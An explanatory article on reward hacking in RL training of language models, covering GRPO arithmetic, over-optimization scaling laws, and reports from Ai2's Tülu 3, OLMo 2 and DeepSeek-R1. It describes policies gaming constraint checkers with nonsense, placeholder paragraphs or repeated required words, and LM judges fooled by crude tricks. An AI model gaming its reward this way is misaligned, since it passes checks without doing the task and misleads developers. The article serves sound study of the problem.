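# Reward hacking reports from openly documented reinforcement-learning pipelines

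## How training rewards are computed, how models game them, and what "open" means

Reward hacking happens when a machine-learning model earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task its developers intended. A coding model, for example, might learn to pass weak tests without writing a working program. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Developers now use this method to teach language models mathematics, programming and step-by-step reasoning. Most companies with the strongest models publish little about the rewards they use. Some developers publish their reward rules, and a few also release the training data, code and intermediate versions of the model, which lets outsiders look for flaws.

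### One step of training

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Training changes the numerical weights used to compute those probabilities. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy".

A step of reinforcement learning begins with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several attempts, known as rollouts, which differ because it draws its tokens at random. A scoring procedure assigns each rollout a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, and the process repeats with new prompts.

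*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. That comes to about 5.3 million rollouts, far too many for people to read, so the developers could teach the model what they wanted only through the scoring procedure.

### Where the reward comes from

One source of rewards is a reward model, a neural network trained to predict how good an answer is. People, or another language model, compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the network learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. It then scores answers that nobody has compared, and those scores can be wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example that if longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the reward model will keep rewarding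 length past the point where it helps. They had seen trained policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

A verifier checks the answer instead of estimating its quality. For mathematics, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with a known one. For code, it runs unit tests, and for instructions such as a word limit, it tests each constraint. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*. They gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

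A verifier can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong or empty one (a false positive). Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested popular rule-based verifiers on short answers to problems from four mathematics training sets. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but the verifiers rejected about 14% of the correct answers, typically because the format differed ("3 hours" against "180 minutes"). They rejected a larger share of correct answers when stronger models wrote them. In programming, false positives are a bigger worry, because unit tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, add that tests for harder coding problems are sparse and increasingly written by models.

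Open-ended conversation has no answer key, so developers may prompt a second language model, called an LM judge, to grade the output. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used one to score chat answers between 0 and 1. A judge handles varied wording far better than a rule does, but it has its own weaknesses. When Huang and colleagues used models to check mathematical answers, tricks as crude as empty characters or garbled text easily fooled every judge that wrote out its reasoning first, while judges that gave only a verdict were much harder to fool. Some judges graded a fixed set of answers more accurately after extra training but were easier to hack once reinforcement learning began. Accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will resist hacking, because a policy does not keep producing ordinary answers as it trains.

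### The arithmetic of a rare exploit

The training algorithm needs some standard for "better than average". An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to supply one. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's researchers dropped that network and compared each rollout with the other rollouts on the same prompt. They called the method Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For a group of rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

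A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

and the update applies that number to every token in the rollout. A positive advantage makes those tokens more probable, a negative one makes them less probable, and the size sets the strength of the push.

Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts at a problem that is too hard for it. Fifteen are ordinary failures and earn 0. The sixteenth is also wrong, but it contains something that gets it past the verifier, and it earns 1. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625. The standard deviation, with the division by group size that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) spells out, is √(1/16 × 15/16), or about 0.242. The false positive therefore gets an advantage of 0.9375/0.242, about +3.87, and each of the others gets about −0.26. The same calculation for other counts gives:

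| Rollouts that earn 1, out of 16 | Advantage of each | Advantage of each rollout that earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

The rarer a success is, the more strongly it is reinforced. On a difficult problem this is desirable if the success is real, but the formula uses only rewards, and a false positive gets the same reward as a correct proof. The last row is worse in one way, because once 15 of 16 rollouts use the exploit, a single ordinary attempt that fails gets a penalty of −3.87.

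A single update makes an exploit only slightly more probable, but the exploit then turns up in more groups, where it again earns an above-average reward and becomes more probable still. Rad and colleagues show that GRPO follows the same kind of equation that biologists use for natural selection, in which a type becomes more common whenever its fitness exceeds the population's average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, repeated GRPO updates settle at a higher probability of success than the starting model had. In that proof, success means a reward of 1, even if the rollout got it through an exploit.

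Training can strengthen an exploit only if the policy produces it at least once. That is a weak safeguard at this scale. In a run of 5.3 million rollouts, an exploit that the starting model uses once in 10,000 attempts would appear about 500 times even if training never made it more common.

Training can still succeed with an imperfect verifier. Rad and colleagues summarise a verifier by J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their analysis, wrong answers die out if J is above zero, with verifier errors only slowing the learning, and take over if J is below zero. When they trained a small model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, the outcome flipped at J = 0, as predicted.

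That is good news about random errors, but less so about exploits. The simplest version of the analysis assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass, whereas an exploit is a particular kind of wrong answer that passes nearly every time. As the policy shifts toward it, a larger share of wrong answers pass and J falls. If a verifier accepts 86% of correct answers, the average Huang and colleagues found, and every wrong answer the policy still gives is an exploit that always works, J is 0.86 − 1, or −0.14, and training favors the exploit over correct answers.

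Ettinger and colleagues left the division by the standard deviation out of the formula because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes this bias. Without the division, the advantages in the example above would shrink to about +0.94 and −0.06, but the ratio between them would still be 15 to 1.

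### Reward hacking and over-optimization

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking in terms of the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, and the proxy reward that stands in for it. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the policy toward outputs that score well on the proxy and worse on the true objective. Over-optimization describes a whole run in which training on an imperfect reward is pushed so far that the reward keeps rising while real performance falls.

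Many researchers use "reward hacking" and "over-optimization" interchangeably, but the two require different evidence. A single rollout can show reward hacking. Detecting over-optimization requires plotting the training reward beside a held-out evaluation, a test that isn't used to compute the reward, and it may occur without any single identifiable trick.

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, gave the subject its quantitative picture. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, trained policies against the smaller models, and tracked what the gold model made of the results. To measure how far a policy had moved from its starting point they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how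 much two probability distributions differ, and took its square root as the distance d. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward gained over the starting model fitted

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

which rises and then falls. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), taking the logarithm as natural. At about 2.7 times that distance the formula gives R = 0: the whole gain has gone. The smaller reward models' own scores meanwhile kept climbing.

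Here α and β are constants fitted to the measured curves. Roughly, α sets how steeply real quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy fails as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues could hold α fixed across reward models of different sizes, while β shrank as the reward model grew. A policy could therefore be optimized further against a larger reward model before its real quality began to fall. Larger policies gained less from training, but their quality peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting point.

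The letter β also has another use, which invites confusion. Many pipelines subtract a KL penalty, so that the policy maximizes

reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

and in this expression β is a weight that the developers choose. DeepSeek set it to 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and to 0.001 for R1-Zero, and Ettinger and colleagues removed the penalty. How much protection it offers is doubtful. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues it acted like stopping early: the policy halted sooner on the same curve, and at any given distance its true quality was no better than without the penalty. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds, a KL penalty limits how far an exploit can carry a model but leaves the flaw in the reward as it was.

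*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of comparison data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gave one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. A developer who wants to double the KL budget without over-optimizing must therefore roughly square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, which again used a large reward model in place of people.

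All of these results concern rewards learned from preferences. The formulas do not carry over directly to program verifiers, because verifiers do not learn from comparison data. Finding out whether the same rise and fall occurs with verifiers requires examining actual training runs, which few developers let outsiders do.

### What "open" means

With a closed model, an outsider can only send prompts and read what the company chooses to publish. This may be enough to catch the finished model cheating on a task, but not to trace the cheating to a particular reward, because the company keeps the reward, the training prompts and the rollouts private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of developers, found them most opaque about training data, computing power, and what happens to their models after release. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation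 Model Transparency Index*, lists Google and OpenAI among six companies that scored no points for basic information about the model.

An open-weight release lets anyone download the model, run it on deliberately flawed tests and count how often it exploits them. An accompanying technical report can also let readers study the reward rules. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek published the weights, the reward rules and settings such as the 16 rollouts per question. The ODI, a British data institute, noted that it shared neither the code nor the training data, and Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) called the release "at best 'open weights'". An outsider can redo the advantage calculation but cannot find out which wrong answers DeepSeek's verifiers accepted, and must rely on the company's account of what happened during training. Stanford (2025) similarly distinguishes an open model, whose weights are public,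 from a transparent company, which discloses its practices, and counts DeepSeek among the open developers that remain quite opaque.

A fully open release adds the training data, code, recipes and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) lists datasets and intermediate checkpoints as components of its "Open Science" class. With such a release, outsiders can feed wrong answers to the verifier, search the training prompts for broken tests, and examine the checkpoints to find where a behaviour first appeared. With enough computing power, they can also repeat the run with a different reward.

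Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, both from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), belong at this level, though Tülu 3 is built on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training data is not public. Lambert and colleagues released everything they added to Llama, but according to the European Open Source AI Index, very little about Llama itself is open apart from its weights. If a Tülu 3 model shows an odd trick, an outsider can check whether the reinforcement learning rewarded it, but not whether Llama had already learned it from its training text.

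Ai2 also trained the base model for Olmo 3 and released the data it used. The European Open Source AI Index's entry for *Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero Code*, one small model in the family, links to the training code and to datasets and weights for both the base and the final model. But the LM judge that graded Olmo 3's chat answers was Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so outsiders can run the judge but cannot examine its training data.

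## The first open reports from Ai2, November 2024 to mid-2025

Ai2 released Tülu 3 in November 2024. The developers first trained Llama 3.1 to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers without a separate reward model. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), used about 30,000 prompts, compared with almost a million examples for SFT. Lambert and colleagues reported over-optimization in the RLVR stage.

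### The reward in Tülu 3

In the RLVR stage the policy maximized

v(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here x is the prompt, y is the policy's answer, and v is the verifier's reward, either 10 or 0. Lambert and colleagues chose 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further. They also gave −10 to any answer that reached the length limit before finishing. The starting model was the DPO checkpoint. The KL divergence needed to cancel the whole reward for a correct answer would be 100 at β = 0.1 and 1,000 at β = 0.01.

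Ai2 trained with PPO and initialized the value network, which estimates expected reward, from a reward model trained on preferences, because that gave the best scores. Learned preferences therefore influenced what counted as better than average, but the reward itself came only from the program.

The 29,946 prompts came from three sources. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, supplied 7,473, and the program compared the last number in each response with the known answer. MATH, a set of competition problems, supplied 7,500. For these, the checker tried several ways to find the final answer, because models often ignored the requested format. The developers made the other 14,973 by adding constraints from IFEval to ordinary instructions from an older Ai2 dataset. IFEval is a benchmark with 25 kinds of constraint that a short Python function can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences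 or a list of words to include.

The final answer to a mathematics problem is most of what the user wants, but for the constraint prompts the program checks only the constraint. One prompt asked for the length of a pen and required the words "timberlike" and "unconnectedly", and the checker looks only for those two words. So for half of its training prompts, Tülu 3 used a verifier that did not distinguish a useful answer from nonsense that met the constraint.

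### Loosening the KL penalty

Lambert and colleagues ran separate experiments on each set of prompts with β at 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, and went as low as 0.001 on GSM8K. The training reward and the score on the matching benchmark rose for all three sets. But the average over their evaluation suite, which also covered knowledge, coding, chat and safety, did not always rise.

Under the heading "Overoptimization Happens", they reported that a lower β let the policy drift further from its starting point, and that more drift usually meant a lower average score. They noted an exception in the experiments that compared a purely verifiable reward with one that also included a reward model's scores, where the run that drifted furthest had the highest average. Drift can therefore be a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how much damage training has done. On GSM8K and MATH, policies that drifted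 further did not necessarily get higher rewards even in training.

In another experiment, policies that started from the weaker SFT checkpoint reached the same training reward as those that started from the DPO checkpoint, but drifted further from where they started. Starting from the DPO checkpoint still usually led to better test scores, a difference that the training reward did not show.

A model's average score can fall without the policy exploiting its verifier. The GSM8K experiments made about 13 passes over the same 7,473 problems, and a model trained only on grade-school arithmetic may get worse at everything else. That would be over-optimization without reward hacking. Determining which one occurred requires reading the policy's outputs.

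### Nonsense that satisfies the checker

Lambert and colleagues read the outputs of the constraint runs and printed two sets of samples in an appendix. The first set comes from a run at β = 0.01. They write in the caption that this policy overoptimized against the reward function and "does not output meaningful content". This is a clear case of reward hacking, because the policy was rewarded for obeying the constraints even though it had stopped answering the question.

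Ai2 presented the second set, from a run at β = 0.1, as a contrast without over-optimization. Most of it is readable. The reply to the pen question estimates 15 to 20 centimeters, then awkwardly works in the required words, saying that a pen might be "timberlike" because it resembles wooden materials and that "unconnectedly" does not really bear on measurement. When another prompt asked for the botanical term "craspedodromous" to appear 25 times, the model replied that printing it that often would be inefficient and tedious.

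Yet one reply in this milder set answers a request for five paragraphs with only the labels "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on, which a program that counts paragraphs would accept. The exploit was therefore already present under a KL penalty ten times as strong. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts like stopping training early.

The samples in the appendix show that the behaviour occurred, but the appendix does not include a count of how often. Outsiders could measure this by repeating the experiment, because Ai2 published the constraint prompts and the training code.

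### What it cost to chase one score

Some runs of the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model reached 89.4 on GSM8K, and some reached 84.8 on IFEval. The 8B model Ai2 released scored 87.6 and 82.4. Lambert and colleagues didn't choose the higher-scoring models because those models tended to do worse on other tests, which lowered their averages.

They limited over-optimization mainly by controlling how far the policy moved. For the final 8B runs they tried values of β up to 0.15 and settled on 0.05. For the 70B model they lowered the learning rate, because a higher one could make the KL divergence explode early and lower the average score. (They give the 70B model's β as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another.) That run's KL divergence stayed well below 1, which left little room for reward hacking, but the model also learned little. Its GSM8K score stayed at 93.5 and its MATH score rose from 62.3 to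 63.0.

They also tested checkpoints every 40 to 100 steps and released one from before the end of the run. Choosing a checkpoint this way helps only if the tests measure something that the reward misses, and tests used to choose a model are no longer an independent check on it. The developers therefore kept a second set of benchmarks that they did not look at until the models were finished. The average on those benchmarks rose slightly between the DPO checkpoint and the final 8B model, from 31.9 to 32.4, so the gains were not confined to the benchmarks used during development.

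Finally, Ai2 kept the reward model's scores out of the reward. Adding them to the verifiable reward on GSM8K worsened results on that benchmark and made the averages noisier, so Ai2 advised, "Do Not Use the Scores from RM". Ai2 also tried an online version of DPO, in which a reward model picked the better of two newly generated answers to a mathematics problem. This brought little or no gain on GSM8K and lowered the MATH score.

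These measures made it less likely that a model would learn the exploit during training, or that the developers would release one that had learned it. None of them changed which outputs the constraint checker accepted.

### The 405B model and OLMo 2

In January 2025 Ai2 applied the same recipe to the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters. The developers used only MATH for RLVR. They dropped GSM8K, on which the model already scored above 94, and the constraint prompts, which had not helped much in early runs. *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) reports that RLVR improved the MATH score more at this size than at 8B or 70B. The score rose from 59.9 to 67.3, but part of that gain was recovery, since the model had scored 63.4 before the DPO stage. The developers stopped training after 75 steps, when they reached the limit of their computing budget and the MATH score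 was still rising. The run was too short to show whether a longer one would have over-optimized.

Ai2 also used the recipe on OLMo 2, a family of models it had trained from scratch. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes three rounds of RLVR for the 13B version. After the first round, which used the full mix of prompts, the model scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development model, so the developers added a round on GSM8K alone and then one on MATH alone. The final GSM8K score was 87.4. This was a reasonable repair, but the developers chose the extra rounds by looking at benchmark scores, so those scores are a less independent check on the result. For the 1B and 32B versions, they replaced PPO with GRPO.

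Because both releases give scores before and after the RLVR stage, it is possible to see what that stage did to seven models:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | Safety | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 84.3 → 87.6 | 42.0 → 43.7 | 81.1 → 82.4 | 87.2 → 85.5 | 64.4 → 64.8 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 93.5 → 93.5 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 89.0 → 88.3 | 75.9 → 76.0 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 94.2 → 95.5 | 59.9 → 67.3 | 85.0 → 86.0 | 85.5 → 86.7 | 79.6 → 80.7 |
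| OLMo 2 1B | 59.0 → 68.3 | 14.1 → 20.7 | 67.1 → 70.1 | 89.9 → 87.6 | 40.6 → 42.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 82.6 → 85.1 | 30.3 → 32.5 | 73.0 → 72.3 | 93.7 → 93.3 | 55.9 → 56.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.3 → 87.4 | 35.2 → 39.2 | 80.2 → 82.6 | 90.3 → 89.7 | 62.0 → 63.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 85.7 → 87.6 | 46.8 → 49.7 | 83.8 → 85.6 | 91.9 → 85.9 | 68.8 → 68.8 |

Nearly all the mathematics scores rose, but the safety score, which mostly measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, fell in six of the seven models. The largest drop was in OLMo 2 32B, where it helped cancel the gains elsewhere and left the average unchanged. In Tülu 3 8B, the drop came mostly from a test built from known "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals. The model's score on that test fell from 69.7 to 62.0.

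This can be explained without assuming that the model exploited the reward. The RLVR prompts rewarded correct answers and obedience to constraints, and none rewarded a refusal, so the reward did nothing to preserve refusals. The 405B model was trained without the constraint prompts and its safety score rose, but that run also left out GSM8K and was much shorter. Nobody ran the comparison that would separate the effects of these differences.

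### Testing on constraints the model has not practised

IFEval's test prompts are new to Tülu 3, but the model was trained on the same 25 kinds of constraint, with the same checking functions. A higher score could therefore mean that the model follows instructions better, or just that it has learned those 25 kinds of constraint.

Lambert and colleagues suspected the second and wrote a test with 52 other constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The 8B model scored 24.3 on it, compared with 82.4 on IFEval. RLVR had added 1.3 points to the model's IFEval score and 0.4 to its score on the new test. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had a similar gap (80.6 on IFEval and 26.1 on the new test), so the problem was not limited to Tülu.

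In July 2025, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, a group that included several of the Tülu 3 developers, introduced IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. The benchmark has 300 prompts and 58 constraints that do not appear in IFEval, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of declarative sentences to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%, and the paper concludes that most models strongly overfit to IFEval.

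The gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, because the developers chose the IFBench constraints partly for their difficulty, and a harder test lowers scores even without overfitting. Their training experiments are better evidence. In one, they trained a policy on the IFEval constraints with different numbers from those in the test, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. This policy consistently did worse than policies whose training had included the tested range, so what it learned was partly tied to the specific numbers it had seen.

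A comparison of training methods supports the same conclusion. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 DPO checkpoint on the same prompts with either GRPO, using the checkers as the reward, or more DPO, using the checkers to sort good answers from bad. GRPO scored 10 points higher on IFEval (89.65 against 79.67) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6 against 29.3). Most of its advantage was on constraints used in training.

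To remedy this, they made the training prompts more varied. They wrote 29 new training constraints, widened the ranges of the numbers in constraints, and put up to five or six constraints in one prompt, with the reward adding up the credit for each. This method, IF-RLVR, raised the 8B DPO checkpoint's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. Tülu 3's original RLVR stage had raised IFBench only to 28.9. IFBench is not a wholly independent test, since the training constraints deliberately cover the same skills, such as counting and copying, but a gain of 19 points on constraints the policy had never seen is hard to explain by memorization.

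A high IFBench score could still come from reward hacking. IFBench uses the same sort of checker as the training reward and does not measure the quality of the response, so a page of nonsense that satisfies the constraint scores as well as a helpful answer. A held-out benchmark of this kind can reveal overfitting to particular constraints, but it cannot detect a policy that produces responses that satisfy the constraints without doing the task.

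### Obeying the constraint and neglecting the question

Pyatkin and colleagues give an example of this. The prompt is a word problem about a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day, and asks how much the shop should cut its price to earn the most. It also requires at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The policy wrote those five words in bold over and over, and gave no calculation or price.

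To see how widespread the neglect was, they asked GPT-4.1 to rate how well each response answered its prompt without the constraint. On both IFEval and IFBench prompts, GPT-4.1 rated the original policy's responses higher than those of the policy trained with IF-RLVR, although the trained policy satisfied more constraints.

This comparison is arguably unfair. If a user asks for a summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet, a summary that complies will read badly, and a judge who doesn't know about the request will mark it down. Some of the lost quality therefore comes from doing as the user asked. The developers had removed prompts where it was impossible to both answer the question and meet the constraint, but in many of the remaining prompts, doing one makes the other harder.

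The 8B model's drop on AlpacaEval 2, from 33.5 to 21.3 after IF-RLVR, is harder to explain away. This benchmark is meant to measure general answer quality, not compliance with checkable constraints. It uses prompts modelled on ordinary requests and compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, correcting for length. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to other benchmarks as slight, which is fair for GSM8K (84.3 to 83.2) and the knowledge test MMLU (68.7 to 66.4), but the model lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval score. Training on constraints had made its answers worse even on prompts where it had little to gain by obeying a constraint.

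### Bringing the reward model back

Their proposed fix was to add a reward model's opinion to the reward, which the Tülu 3 developers had advised against eight months earlier. They used the 8B reward model from the Tülu 3 release. If V is the reward from the constraint checkers and S is the reward model's score, the final reward F was

- F = V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- F = V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or below
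- F = V if V is 0 or below

They chose 7 because it was about the reward model's average score. Under this rule, a good answer that satisfies no constraint still gets no extra reward. If two answers satisfy the same constraints and only one scores above 7, that one gets 1.5 more.

The extra term matters because GRPO learns from differences in reward between rollouts on the same prompt. Once every rollout satisfies the prompt's constraints, the checkers alone give them all the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if some of the rollouts are nonsense. The extra term gives rollouts on opposite sides of the threshold different rewards, so training can make the nonsense less common again.

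After 1,100 steps the scores were as follows, beside those of the other 8B models:

| 8B model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO checkpoint (starting point) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Released Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| IF-RLVR, checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| IF-RLVR with the reward model added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Adding the reward model recovered most of the lost answer quality. Pyatkin and colleagues call the combination a good solution and write that it scores slightly lower on following instructions. But on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, the score is nearly 15 points lower. That drop erases about three quarters of the gain from IF-RLVR and leaves the policy barely above the released Tülu 3.

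Some of that may be due to the settings. The mixed run used 8 rollouts per prompt, while the standard setup used 16, and the standard runs took about 2,000 steps. A longer run or a smaller bonus from the reward model might have kept more of the IFBench gain. The paper recommends more work on how to combine the two rewards.

The two papers may give opposite advice because their verifiers leave out different things. On GSM8K, the verifier tests nearly everything that matters about an answer, so a reward model's score mostly adds noise. On constraint prompts, the verifier doesn't check whether the response answers the question, so even a noisy score for that adds information, though it also gives the policy a second target to exploit.

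## DeepSeek-R1's account, January to September 2025

In January 2025, half a year before Pyatkin and colleagues brought a reward model back into Ai2's recipe, DeepSeek released R1-Zero and R1, which learned mathematics and programming from rule-based rewards. DeepSeek gave its reasons for avoiding reward models on reasoning tasks in a preprint dated 22 January, and again in a peer-reviewed version that *Nature* published on 17 September. The *Nature* version, which a revised preprint closely follows, adds a graph of a run in which DeepSeek says it observed reward hacking.

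### What changed between the two versions

The January preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* mentions reward hacking in one sentence of its description of R1-Zero's reward. The developers did not use a neural reward model because "we find that the neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, and because retraining one takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. The words "we find" suggest that they had seen it happen, but they gave no data or examples.

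In September they based the decision on "our observation that neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking". They also stated the rule more broadly. The January sentence was about R1-Zero, while the later one covers reasoning tasks in general, including those used to train R1. Much of the supporting detail is new:

| Subject | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking of neural reward models | One sentence, no data | A short section with a graph, and a paragraph on limitations |
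| Process reward models | Among the failed attempts, in the main text | The same passage, in the supplement |
| Preference rewards for R1 | No numbers | Size of both datasets and number of training steps |
| Language-consistency reward | A "slight" cost, no data | An experiment with graphs |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | Subjects only | Counts and answer formats for each subject |

### A reward made of rules

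R1-Zero's reward is the sum of two parts with equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

The accuracy part of the reward comes from the usual verifiers: answer matching for mathematics (1 for a match, 0 otherwise) and test cases for code. The format part rewards the policy for placing its reasoning between two tags.

DeepSeek did not state the size of the format reward. If it is also 1 or 0, a wrong answer with the tags earns as much as a correct answer without them. This matters only early in training, because once every rollout has the tags, the format reward adds the same amount to each one, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's mean.

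The September version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists the prompts: 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. It avoided some verifier errors by choosing tasks that a program could check.

Even these tasks have weaknesses. The science questions have four to eight options, so a random guess is right 12.5% to 25% of the time, and the verifier cannot distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge. Rad and colleagues found that random errors mostly slow learning, and lucky guesses are closer to those errors than to an exploit that works every time.

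The rules also leave the reasoning unchecked. The format reward depends only on the tags, not on the text between them, and the accuracy reward depends only on the final answer. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the researcher Kambhampati gives a related warning that people have read too much human thinking into the models' outputs.

There is good evidence that the policy learned the intended skill in mathematics. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (71.0% in the January preprint). AIME 2024 was a held-out evaluation, because DeepSeek took its mathematics training prompts only from competitions before 2023 and removed text that overlapped with the tests. A policy that had mainly learned to fool the answer checker would not have improved like this. The result is less informative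 about the programming rewards, where weak test cases are the main concern.

DeepSeek's second reason for using rules was that retraining a reward model is costly and complex. A reward model learns from a fixed set of answers. As the policy changes, it starts to write different kinds of answers, and the developers may have to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. This reason is connected to the first, because a reward model that no policy could exploit would seldom need retraining.

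Reward models of this kind also take a lot of compute to run. DeepSeek's later reward model for helpfulness has the same architecture as R1, whose base model has 671 billion parameters, and it must process every rollout it scores. The rule-based checks need no GPU memory, and DeepSeek ran the slow ones while its GPUs did other work. DeepSeek's breakdown of the $294,000 training cost doesn't list reward models separately, so it is unknown how much money the rule-based checks saved.

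### The case against process reward models

A process reward model scores the steps of a solution, so in principle developers can use it to reward sound reasoning as well as a correct final answer. DeepSeek tried one early in R1's development and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts in both versions.

The developers gave three reasons. It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and people cannot label enough steps. Finally, they wrote that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and repeated the point about retraining.

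"Inevitably" is much stronger than the "may" used elsewhere in the preprint, and the cited evidence does not justify it. In the cited work by Gao and colleagues, the reward models scored whole answers rather than steps, and the policies improved before they got worse, so a developer who stopped in time would have ended up with a better policy than they started with.

DeepSeek found process reward models useful for choosing the best of several answers and for guiding a search, but judged that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation. It added that its failure did not prove the approach unworkable. The supplement to the *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, also cites the company's 2024 paper, *DeepSeekMath*, as an example of work with process-based rewards. DeepSeek published no measurements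 from the attempt, so readers cannot tell which of the three problems contributed most to the failure.

### The reward models in R1's last stage

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general conversation. DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages to correct these problems. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and applied reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks. It then used the resulting model to generate training examples, fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 of them, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used two reward models in this last round because it could not use fixed rules to judge whether a poem or a piece of advice is good.

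The developers trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model, judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order each time because LM judges can favor whichever answer comes first. The developers averaged the four scores and kept only pairs whose averages differed by more than 1. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, which addresses the length bias that Gao and colleagues had described. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored only the final response, not the reasoning before it.

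These precautions deal with two known biases, but they cannot remove DeepSeek-V3's other biases. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the reward models as a way to capture human preferences, but the helpfulness labels came from DeepSeek-V3. A policy trained on this reward learns what DeepSeek-V3 tends to rate highly, which may differ from what people want.

For safety, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under its guidelines, and trained a second model to tell the two apart. This model evaluated the whole response, including the reasoning. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness or the safety set, and only the matching model scored the response.

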